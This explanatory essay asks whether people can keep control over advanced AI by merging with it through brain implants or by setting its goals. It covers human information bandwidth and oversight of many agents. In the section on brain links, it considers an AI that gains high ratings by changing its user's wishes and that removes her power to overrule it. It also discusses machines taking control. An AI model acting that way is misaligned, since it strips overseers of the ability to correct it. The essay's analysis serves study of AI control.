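# Whether humans could keep the upper hand by merging with AI or by setting its goals

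## What keeping the upper hand means, and the two proposals

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do work for which people need intelligence. Such machines already do some of this work better than people, and many researchers expect them eventually to do most of it better. If they come to plan and invent better than people do, it is unclear whether people would still decide what the machines are for. Two proposals are meant to keep that decision with people. One is for people to merge with the machines, so that the greater intelligence belongs to a human being or to a partnership that includes one. The other is to let the machines do the thinking while people choose the goals.

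The question is now a practical one. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025) wrote that 2025 had brought agents (AI programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) capable of real cognitive work such as programming, and he forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems that could reach novel insights. Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and has an interest in talking up its products, but as of October 2026 his forecast looks reasonable. The leading systems write software and work on research problems for hours with little help. The people who assign the work often cannot check all of it, though the laboratories say that people still set the priorities.

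### Three abilities

Keeping the upper hand over AI systems means remaining able to decide what the systems aim at, notice when they go wrong, and stop or redirect them. People can lose any one of these abilities while keeping the others.

The ability to notice a problem is the easiest to overlook. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used a medical comparison to explain it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand because they get no feedback about the position of their limbs. Similarly, the operator of a very fast machine can have a working off switch but not learn in time that they should press it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may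 go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Keeping the upper hand means staying in control, which is different from being cleverer, though people may lose control because they are less clever than machines. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage by Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, saying that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species ought to feel greatly humbled. Control without superior intelligence is therefore at least conceivable, but Turing was not confident of it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, reproduces another of his remarks from the same year, that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

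Having the upper hand is also different from being safe. If an AI system never harmed anyone but nobody could redirect it, people would be safe without having the upper hand. People who kept all three abilities could still be unsafe, because they could use those abilities to start a war.

Being well treated is also not the same as being in charge. Elon Musk, the entrepreneur behind the brain-implant company Neuralink, said in 2017 that people would either find some way to merge with AI or be left behind, useless or like a pet. According to GeekWire, he added that life as a house cat would be a good outcome. A cat may live very comfortably, but it has no say in whether the household moves. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered a similar future, in which people live as inferiors beside AI systems that value human happiness above everything else. He thought even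 this would be much worse than living with them as peers.

### The argument for merging

One proposal for keeping humans in control is a merger, meaning any arrangement where a person and an AI system make decisions as a single unit.

1. The danger from powerful AI lies in a gap between two parties, people and machines, with separate aims and unequal abilities.
2. Joining people with the machines removes the gap, because only one party is left.
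3. So people stay in charge.

Altman stated the danger most plainly in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and wanted "one team" whose members all care about everyone's well-being. The alternative he saw was that humanity would serve as the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then stops being used.) He thought machines smarter than people would arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first, and he called for worldwide coordination to begin early.

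Altman also held that the merge was already under way, but his evidence fits poorly with the conclusion that people stay in charge. He wrote that phones control us and tell us what to do, feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He found these systems very hard to resist himself. If that is the early merge, people are closely joined to the machines and are losing the ability to choose their own direction. His picture of one team also assumes that its members all care for one another, which would already solve the problem of conflicting aims. The shared concern prevents the conflict, and two separate species could in principle have that too.

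The argument therefore depends most on the claim that joining removes the gap. For that to be true, the joined unit must be closely connected and also have a single set of aims, which must be the person's. Tim Urban, in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, relayed Musk's hope that an AI layer in the mind would feel like part of oneself, so that a person who got an answer from it would feel that she had found the answer. Even if it did, that feeling would not show which part had made the decision. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, looked for a clear account of how merging would work, found none, and concluded that merging could help only if the AI system already had acceptable goals or did not pursue a goal to the utmost.

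Part of the trouble is that the word covers arrangements of very different depth:

- *Interface.* A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described the devices of the time as treatments for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and paralysis, with implants for healthy people a far-off hope.
- *Enhancement.* Genetic changes or added hardware would raise the powers of the brain itself, for example by letting a person hold more items in mind at once.
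- *Uploading.* A computer would run a working copy of a particular brain. In one version that Chalmers describes, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a simulation. In another, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one after another.
- *Teamwork.* A person and an AI system decide together with no physical link between them. Chess players call such a pair a centaur.
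- *Everyday reliance.* People let phones and chatbots do more and more of their remembering, searching and choosing. Musk, in Axios' *Elon Musk*, counted phones, computers and watches as a "tertiary layer" that people already have on top of their own cognition. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay of 2024, traces the fusion back at least to writing, which made long chains of reasoning possible by letting people look at their own thoughts.

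An uploaded mind fits the idea of two parties becoming one fairly well. Friendship with a chatbot, which Altman also counted as a possible merge, hardly fits it, because the chatbot remains a separate system that a company trains and runs. Success with one form of merging is therefore weak evidence for another. With the deeper forms, it is also unclear whether those in charge would still be "people", as the conclusion says. Chalmers expected that humans who wanted to match the speed and capacity of machines would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Whoever was then in charge would be a descendant of humanity in some sense, and Chalmers discusses at length whether they would be the same person as before.

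### The argument for choosing the goals

The rival proposal accepts the gap in ability and tries to make it harmless.

1. Intelligence supplies means and does not supply ends.
2. People supply the ends.
3. So people stay in charge.

A final goal is wanted for its own sake, and a subgoal is pursued as a step towards it. Wiener's factory owner had profit as his final goal, and making bottles was a subgoal. He mistakenly gave the machine the subgoal as though it were the final goal.

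*Humanity's Next Leap* describes an attractive future in which everyone is the chief executive of a vast organisation of AI workers with expertise in every field. A lack of technical skill would no longer hold anyone back. People's success would depend on the number and quality of the goals they chose to pursue, along with their charm, ambition and access to energy.

The view that intelligence does not determine a being's goals is an old one in philosophy. Chalmers traces it to David Hume, who thought a being could have any values, however rational it was. Immanuel Kant held the opposite view, that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a sufficiently intelligent system might examine the goals people gave it and reject them as irrational. The outcome might be benign,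 but people would have lost the power to set the system's goals. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain.

Hume's view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal gives the proposal only limited support. It implies that a very capable machine could have people's goals, but it doesn't make that likely, since the machine could also have countless others. Chalmers observed that designers who program a system directly might write its goals in, whereas designers who rely on learning can shape only the starting state, the learning procedure and the rewards. Designers of the large AI systems of the 2020s rely on learning. An error in the goals need not be dramatic to matter. Chalmers thought that if a powerful system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run.

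So the goal-setting argument depends most on a demanding version of the claim that people supply the ends. The system must really work towards the aims people choose, and those aims must stay open to change. Even then, this alone does not establish that people keep the upper hand, because whoever chooses the means makes most of the decisions. Wiener compared intelligent machines with the educated Greek slaves of Roman households. Masters want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposed that a philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions, though the master presumably still gave the orders.

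### From 1960 to Merge Labs

Both proposals took shape within a few years of each other, and at first one author could combine them. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes unlike organisms that cannot live without each other, such as the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He called the sample inadequate, as he was its only subject. He proposed that computers take over this clerical work in close, real-time cooperation with people, who would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

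In this form of merger, people and machines would work as a team, and people would set the goals, "at least in the early years", as Licklider wrote. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, so the partnership would be temporary. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about fifteen years to use the partnership, though he allowed that it might be ten or five hundred. Some later writers looked to partnership for lasting control, which Licklider had not claimed it would provide.

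Wiener's article appeared two months after Licklider's. He had watched checkers programs learn to beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, and he concluded that people lose fully effective control of such machines. He warned that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a colourful imitation of it. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

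The British statistician I. J. Good put his hopes in the machine's character. In a 1959 lecture that Stafforini excerpts, he predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and said that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out this condition, as Gizmodo points out, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The condition is strange because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before they knew how to make it cooperative.

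The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized such ideas in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected human-level AI by 2030, and Chalmers noted that this date rested on estimates of when engineers could emulate an entire human brain. Chalmers listed four possible outcomes for people in a world of superior machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He also advised building AI from human minds before other kinds, if possible, because such systems would probably start with values that people share and faults that people understand.

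Musk started a company, Neuralink, to act on this preference. Fortune (2017) reported that it was registered in California as a medical research company, and described his complaint that speech and typing convey thoughts too slowly. Fortune later dated the founding to 2016. In 2018 Musk said the long-term aim was symbiosis with AI. He also gave a political reason, that governments and large corporations should not have a monopoly on digital intelligence. That concern is about which people have the upper hand, and an implant could spread the benefits of AI widely without giving anyone more power to correct it.

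Altman has since put alignment ahead of merging. In *The Gentle Singularity* he still expected the merge to happen, slowly, with some people choosing to "plug in". But his suggested path starts with the alignment problem, making AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and does not include merging. In January 2026 Merge Labs, a company he co-founded, raised money to build brain interfaces, $252 million according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI justifies its own stake by arguing that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express intent. On that account, the implant is a better way to tell a machine what one wants, and its value for control depends on how much a brain can send through it.

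## How much a brain can tell a machine

Elon Musk's plan to reach symbiosis with AI through a fast brain implant rests on his complaint that people think faster than they can speak or type. He called this a "bandwidth problem" in a 2018 remark that Zheng and Meister (2024) quote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. (Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry each second.)

This can work only if two things are true, and neither is obviously true. People must think faster than they can type or speak, and the machine must be able to send the brain information it can use faster than people can read or listen.

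### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, doubt that the fast stream exists. They gathered measurements spanning most of a century and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second.

One bit settles one yes-or-no question, so ten bits pick out one option among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. To measure a person's information rate, researchers count how many different things the person could have done in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. A typist who strikes a key slightly harder produces the same text, so the extra force adds no information.

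Take a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. It is tempting to count the keys on the keyboard and credit each keystroke with about 5 bits, but English is far too predictable for that. Someone who has read "what will be the next let" hardly needs to see the rest of the word. Once readers take account of what came before, each character of English tells them only about 1 bit. So the typist's rate is:

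2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Meister put the result another way in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that slow fingers are not what limits the typist. In this sport, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. In 2023 Tommy Cherry, an American teenager, did this in 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he had to take in about 65 bits to know which one he was holding. That gives 65 ÷ 5.5, or about 11.8 bits per second, while his hands had little to do. Blindfolded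 cubers also tend to spend about as long looking as turning. If slow hands were the limit, looking would take only a small part of the time.

Cherry still had to hold the pattern in memory for several seconds, so memory storage might have limited the rate. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at memory contests. In "Speed Cards", a competitor inspects a shuffled deck and recalls its order five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record holder learned the order, which contains about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds of inspection. That is nearly 18 bits per second, so a much longer wait before recall did not lower the rate.

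Their table of other activities shows how loose the round number is:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
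| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest rate is about ten times the lowest, probably in part because the methods differ. Zheng and Meister put listening to a talk at 13 bits per second because they assume 1 bit per character, while the figure of 39 for speech comes from a different way of estimating how predictable language is. So "10 bits" is best read as "somewhere between 5 and 50". The difference hardly matters for Musk's purposes, because even 50 bits per second is very slow for a computer, and an interface that made people five times faster would still leave them very far behind.

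The senses are much faster. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones of one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The eye's own circuits compress this data at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister use a billion bits per second as the rate at which the senses gather data, which is 100 million times the rate of behaviour. They say nobody has explained this ratio. A single neuron in the cortex, firing only a few times a second, can convey about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

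People feel that they have much more in their heads than they can get out, which Zheng and Meister call "the Musk illusion". The feeling arises because a person could take any one of about a thousand actions in the next second, and having all those options open feels like being able to carry them all out at once. In practice, people carry out actions one after another, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes connected them, and that he could use a telephone instead.

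### Whether the figure is too low

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski disputed the number in a 2025 reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Sauerbrei had told The New York Times (2024) that counting the nervous system's unconscious signals would give a vastly higher rate, but he called the case for the number "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

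This looks like a disagreement about what to count. The signals that keep a walker from falling over carry a lot of information, and a full account of the brain has to include them, but they don't reveal what the walker wants. People direct an AI system through deliberate choices, and Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for those. The part of the mind that selects what to attend to may be slower still. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable a display was and how long people saw it. From the accuracy of the answers, they estimated that this selecting function could handle 3 to 4 bits per second.

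Paradromics, which develops a brain implant and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, raises a different objection, based on how much information it takes to describe a person's posture. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the company, Angle takes 14 groups of joints, gives each only 10 possible positions and samples them 10 times a second. One position out of 10 carries about 3.3 bits, so describing posture takes 14 × 3.3 × 10, or roughly 465 bits per second. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, a popular version of the argument, adds that people whose conscious decisions ran at only 10 bits per second should be unable to manage even simple daily tasks.

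That does not follow, because people do not decide the position of each joint. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a skilled cube solver, who may make only a few decisions a second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Trained movement routines, the spinal cord, the cerebellum and the sense of touch handle the grip and the fingers. Most of the 465 bits therefore describe details of the body's movement that nobody chose.

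Angle makes a better point about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a ball at the left hoop when a picture shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice takes one bit. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but would lose the fun of throwing it. This is a good reason to build rich interfaces for patients who want to see and move again, but it has little to do with whether people can direct AI systems. Angle concedes that, judged purely by tasks completed, the data rates of present implants would already be enough for people to leave their bodies behind and run robots through a chat window. His concession is somewhat more credible because his company would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

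Musk could still be right, because every measurement so far comes from people using their natural bodies. As Jiang notes, a faster inner stream of plans could exist undetected. Jiang also offers an evolutionary reason to doubt this. Across mammals, brain volume has grown several thousandfold, but the brain's rhythms have kept much the same frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may set this pace, since a brain gains nothing by issuing commands faster than the body can follow them. If he is right, the slowness is built into the brain's timing and would remain even if an implant bypassed the muscles. This evidence is only suggestive. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said in Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit.

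Meister told the same magazine that nobody understands why people cannot have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Someone who could would produce 10,000 bits per second, and a fast connection to a machine would then be useful. But engineers would have to change how the brain thinks to make this possible, because a faster connection would not let it think more thoughts at once.

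### What the devices convey

Makers of brain implants often report how many electrodes a device has. That number indicates how much of the brain's activity the device can pick up, not how much the person can tell a machine. A device may record an enormous volume of signals that yield little information relevant to the task. Even among the signals it can interpret, Jiang counts as communication only what the user would select and confirm. A word can be active in the brain's language areas merely because the person considered it before rejecting it.

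Good recording is still necessary. Angle compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a car to read the few characters on its number plate. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of data to recover 10 bits per second reliably. High-capacity implants could therefore be useful even if Zheng and Meister are right about the speed of thought.

The implants they cite were slower than ordinary speech or skilled typing. In a 2021 study, a system decoded its user's intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second at 1 bit per character. A 2023 speech implant reached 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed and so roughly 5 bits per second. The field is young, and later devices will probably do better. Such rates are a very large gain for someone who can neither speak nor type. But as these implants improve, they approach the rate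 of fluent speech, and people who can speak can already talk to a computer at about that rate.

Devices that need no surgery can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people pointing at targets on a screen managed 4.78 to 6.37 bits per second with the mouse and 0.32 to 0.47 with the Brainfingers device. The mouse was ten to twenty times faster, though this is weak evidence of what an electrode inside the brain could do.

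A decoder with a good model of language can make an implant faster by guessing the rest of a word or sentence, which saves the user many separate selections. Jiang counts this as a real gain, and for a paralysed user it is one. But it also makes it harder to calculate how much the user is communicating, because when the system fills in most of a sentence, it makes most of the choices, and the user may only approve the result. The more a decoder draws on half-formed or suppressed language, the more candidates the user has to check, and people check things slowly.

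This matters for Merge Labs, the brain-interface company Altman co-founded. When OpenAI announced its investment, it wrote that Merge was working on interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" that combine biology, devices and AI. The announcement contains no measured rate and no results from human participants. It also leaves unclear whether "bandwidth" means the volume of brain signals a device records or the number of decisions a person can convey through it. Only the second would help people direct an AI system. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what the user intends from "limited and noisy signals", and the AI would have to supply more of the message when the signals are noisier.

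### Getting knowledge into the brain

Sending information from a machine to a brain looks more promising at first, because the brain seems to have plenty of room. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits each and get an upper limit of about 50 terabytes on the brain's storage. Someone who took in 10 bits per second nonstop for a hundred years would collect less than 4 gigabytes. An implant that could write directly to memory might therefore, in principle, deliver several lifetimes of study in an afternoon.

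A machine that sent information to a brain would have to write it in a format the brain can use. Computers that exchange files follow a shared convention about what the bits stand for. Brains have no such convention, because each has formed its connections through its own experience. A belief such as "penicillin kills bacteria" is useful to a person only when it links to what she already thinks about infections, medicines and the reliability of doctors, and those links differ from person to person.

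Reading avoids the problem because the reader's own brain translates the text, at 28 to 45 bits per second. If an implant sent sentences directly to the visual areas of the brain, the brain would still have to translate them, so the person would learn little faster than from a page. To be much faster, the implant would have to write the finished belief into the brain. Nobody can do that yet, because nobody can read the format in which a brain holds a belief.

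Scientists have not settled where the brain stores lasting memories. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) reviews the standard view that a memory consists of strengthened synapses among neurons that fire together. In support of this view, experimenters have triggered memories by stimulating particular cells and have even implanted memories without any prior training, so writing memories into the brain is possible, if only crudely. But Cook also lists findings that this view does not easily explain. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the tiny spines that carry synapses are replaced every two weeks, although memories can last much longer. Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suspects that the machinery for reading DNA in the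 cell nucleus stores memories, but he presents this as speculation. An engineer who wanted to install a course in chemistry would have to know whether to alter the synapses, the nucleus or both.

Skills are also hard to transfer, because they depend on the body as well as the brain. Jiang considers copying a pattern of brain activity from a pianist to another person. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, but the pianist's years of practice tuned it to a different body. Jiang thinks stimulation may well speed up learning by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise.

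Attempts at artificial vision suggest that even the simplest kind of input to the brain is difficult. In some forms of blindness the light-sensitive cells die but the nerve fibres behind them survive, so companies implanted electrodes in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. The brain only has to process these signals as it does in normal sight. Every patient in the trials that Zheng and Meister review remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business. Zheng and Meister recommend a computer that describes the scene aloud, since people take in so few bits of information from a scene anyway. Angle agrees that this is more useful for now but thinks that people who want to see again will not accept it permanently.

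*From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* proposes a more radical design, in which outside modules connect to the brain and work alongside its own circuits. This is meant to make bandwidth matter less. The paper argues that humans do not have better eyes or faster fingers than chimpanzees, so our advantage must come from more internal computation. Extra computation might then make a person much more capable even through a fairly narrow connection. The paper also makes a testable prediction that well-structured patterns of stimulation will be easier to tell apart through the same number of channels. If such modules worked, they would take part in a person's thinking, and signals written into the brain might alter what she wants as well as what she knows.

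### Twelve bits per agent

Suppose that one person directs 30,000 AI agents, a number that comes from a report by the AI company Anthropic. She works for ten hours without a break, at 10 bits per second:

10 bits/s × 36,000 s = 360,000 bits

360,000 bits ÷ 30,000 agents = 12 bits per agent

Twelve bits are enough to choose among 4,096 (2¹²) options. At 1 bit per character, they come to about two words of ordinary English. If she speaks at 39 bits per second instead, each agent gets about 47 bits a day, or about nine words.

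She also has to find out what the agents are doing. If she spent the whole ten hours reading at 45 bits per second, she could read about 54 characters from each agent, roughly one line of text, and would have no time left to give instructions.

When a person chooses from a list of options that an AI system prepared, the choice is real, but the system holds much of the power. Suppose an agent could follow any of 2¹⁰⁰ different plans, a modest number for a task with many steps. Picking one of them takes 100 bits. A person who chooses from a list of 4,096 plans supplies 12 of those bits, and whoever wrote the list has already supplied the other 88. If an AI system drafts 4,096 budgets and every one spends more than last year's, the person cannot choose a cut, however carefully they compare the drafts.

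A fast implant would change this only a little. It could send a longer list to her brain or a longer answer back, but she would still think about the options no faster than before.

However, bits measure how many alternatives a message rules out, not how important it is. "Stop" is a one-bit answer to whether to continue, and it may be the most important thing she says all year. She also doesn't have to divide her instructions among the agents. At the typist's rate, she could write a 1,000-character policy in 100 seconds and send it to all 30,000 at once. People run large organisations in much the same way.

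Short messages can do so much because, as Jiang puts it, a few words can call on a large body of shared knowledge. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed person who tells a robotic exoskeleton "sip beer". The machine supplies most of the bits by working out the reach, the grip and the angle of the glass, and she would gain nothing by specifying these details herself.

With a larger task it is harder to know which bits those are. Someone who tells 30,000 agents to "increase sales" leaves them to decide what to promise customers and which laws to read narrowly, and she may care very much about both. Whether they decide as she would want depends on how well they understand her and on whether they want to do what she meant. She can still halt them all with one word, but first she has to learn that something is wrong. With one line per agent per day, she will mostly learn it from summaries,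 probably written by other machines.

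## Who steers when a brain and an AI are joined

Suppose engineers could safely implant a link that carries as much information as anyone could want in both directions between a person's brain and a very capable AI system. The person and the system would reach decisions together, but it would still be unclear whose decisions they were.

According to Wait But Why, Musk hoped that a person joined to an AI would experience a disagreement with it as an argument with herself, much as people argue with their own hunger or laziness. niplav thinks the comparison fails. The brain circuits behind hunger do not plan better than the cortex, but a superhuman AI would plan better than the person joined to it, and it might be pursuing different goals.

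### What a cable leaves unchanged

A link to a brain gives an AI system a new source of input and a new place to send its output, but the link does not by itself change the aims the system acquired in training.

The link doesn't make the system more reliable either. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces a day and alerts him to possible threats. Changing a picture by less than 1 per cent could make image-recognition systems of that time mistake a person for a bicycle, and criminals could learn to exploit such errors. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but if an alert reaches the guard as a hunch rather than on a screen, he may not realise that there is anything to distrust.

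Defenders of merging can answer that the system would change over time. People who live together for years often come to share aims, and an AI that received all of a person's approval and dismay would have much richer data to learn from than the ratings people give chatbots. In the simplest design that niplav describes, the system shows the person possible outcomes, reads how desirable she finds each one, and looks for ways to bring about those she rated highest.

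This would give her control only under demanding conditions. The signal would have to represent what she wants on reflection, and niplav doubts that the brain separates final goals from subgoals and habits in a form a machine could use. She would have to understand what she was rating, because a pleasing outcome may depend on a plan whose harms she cannot see. Her feedback would also have to keep up with the AI. If the link makes her twice as good at supervising, she loses that advantage once the AI becomes twice as capable.

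The hardest condition to meet is that the system learns to serve the user's wishes rather than to produce high ratings. Over a two-way link, the easiest way to get a high rating may be to change the person who gives it. niplav adds that an AI with some other goal would have a reason to remove her power to overrule it, since she could get in its way. Her feedback would therefore have to work early, while the system was still weak enough to correct. That may be possible, but developers face the same task without an implant, and the link helps only if they lack good enough data about people.

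Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further and argue that safety cannot come from constraining an AI system from outside. They want designers to treat the person and the AI as one thinking system, in which each regulates the other and the person keeps the goals and value judgements. Theirs is a position paper, and it includes no experiment showing that this arrangement holds when the AI is more capable than the person. They suggest measuring how closely the two are coupled by their mutual information, which is how much knowing one's decisions reduces uncertainty about the other's, in bits.

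That number cannot show who is steering, because it is the same in both directions:

I(person; AI) = I(AI; person)

Suppose a person and an AI face a series of evenly balanced yes-or-no choices and always agree. Their mutual information is 1 bit per choice whether the AI always follows the person or the person always follows the AI. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to change the AI's advice at random and see whether the person's choices changed, then do the reverse. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest checking how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which comes closer to such a test.

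### Implanted wishes

A link that writes to the brain could change the person's wishes, which we have so far treated as fixed when asking whether the AI would follow them. Surgeons have already produced simple wishes by stimulating the brain with an electrode.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, applied electric current to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the lower part of the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side. Stimulating the same area on the left made patients want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made these movements, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor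 cortex, further forward, patients moved but firmly denied that they had.

Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, describes how electrical stimulation of the brain felt to patients. Without prompting, they all used words such as "will" and "desire". After a stronger current, one man said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Yong contrasts these reports with a 1991 experiment by Itzhak Fried, who stimulated a different area and produced urges that seemed to go beyond the patient's own will.

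| Area stimulated | What patients felt | What their muscles did |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, weaker current | Their own wish to move | Nothing |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | That they had moved | Nothing |
| Premotor cortex | That they had not moved | Moved |
| Supplementary motor area (Fried) | An irresistible urge | Moved, with enough current |

This evidence is limited and comes from people with brain tumours. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2010) notes that only four patients received the parietal stimulation, and that a nearby tumour might have reorganised the cortex in one of them. The study's own magnetic stimulation of a parietal area produced no sensation of movement, but it used much shorter bursts and a mostly different spot. A wish to lick one's lips is also very different from a wish to sell a house or trust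 a politician.

However, stimulation can change what people care about more broadly. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* (2013) is based on interviews with 14 patients who had electrodes deep in the brain to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt different as soon as the current came on. One compared it to suddenly being very much in love, and another became happier and "somewhat more indifferent". A third said, "I am back again: I can feel myself again." This is a great relief for someone with a crippling disorder, and the treatment may well have made her herself again. But the feeling alone would not show whether the device had restored her concerns or replaced them.

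*Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a thought experiment about a woman who waves at an acquaintance. Normally, the sight of him sets off a chain of brain activity that ends in an intention to wave, and the intention moves her arm. A device could start the chain near its end by stimulating the neurons that form the intention, and the rest would happen as usual. She has no separate record of where her intentions come from, so she can only go by how they feel, and this one would feel normal. Fried's patients did notice something odd, so people can sometimes detect implanted wishes, but a system that learned from a person's reactions could learn which patterns of stimulation she doesn't notice.

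The same experiments suggest a worrying possibility, that a person could in principle be sure she had pressed the off switch when her finger had never moved. Patients in those experiments believed they had moved when they had not. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, a 2020 study, reports the reverse, that current to the premotor cortex interrupted a hand movement and left patients unaware that they had stopped. Nobody has tried anything like this with an AI system.

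### What patients with adaptive implants report

The closest thing today to a person merged with AI is a patient with a closed-loop stimulator, a device that reads brain activity and automatically adjusts its stimulation in response. Doctors use these devices to prevent epileptic seizures and treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing them for depression.

Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* that whether these patients experience the stimulation as their own agency or as an outside influence is largely unexplored. They reviewed 66 clinical studies and found none that evaluated how the device affected a patient's identity. The literature contains far more discussion than data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, also from 2025, covers 77 works, of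 which 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces and 2 contained quantitative data.

In interviews reported in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), 57 per cent of researchers working on adaptive stimulators raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One imagined a patient who would say that her tremor does not represent her, but that her mood is much closer to who she is.

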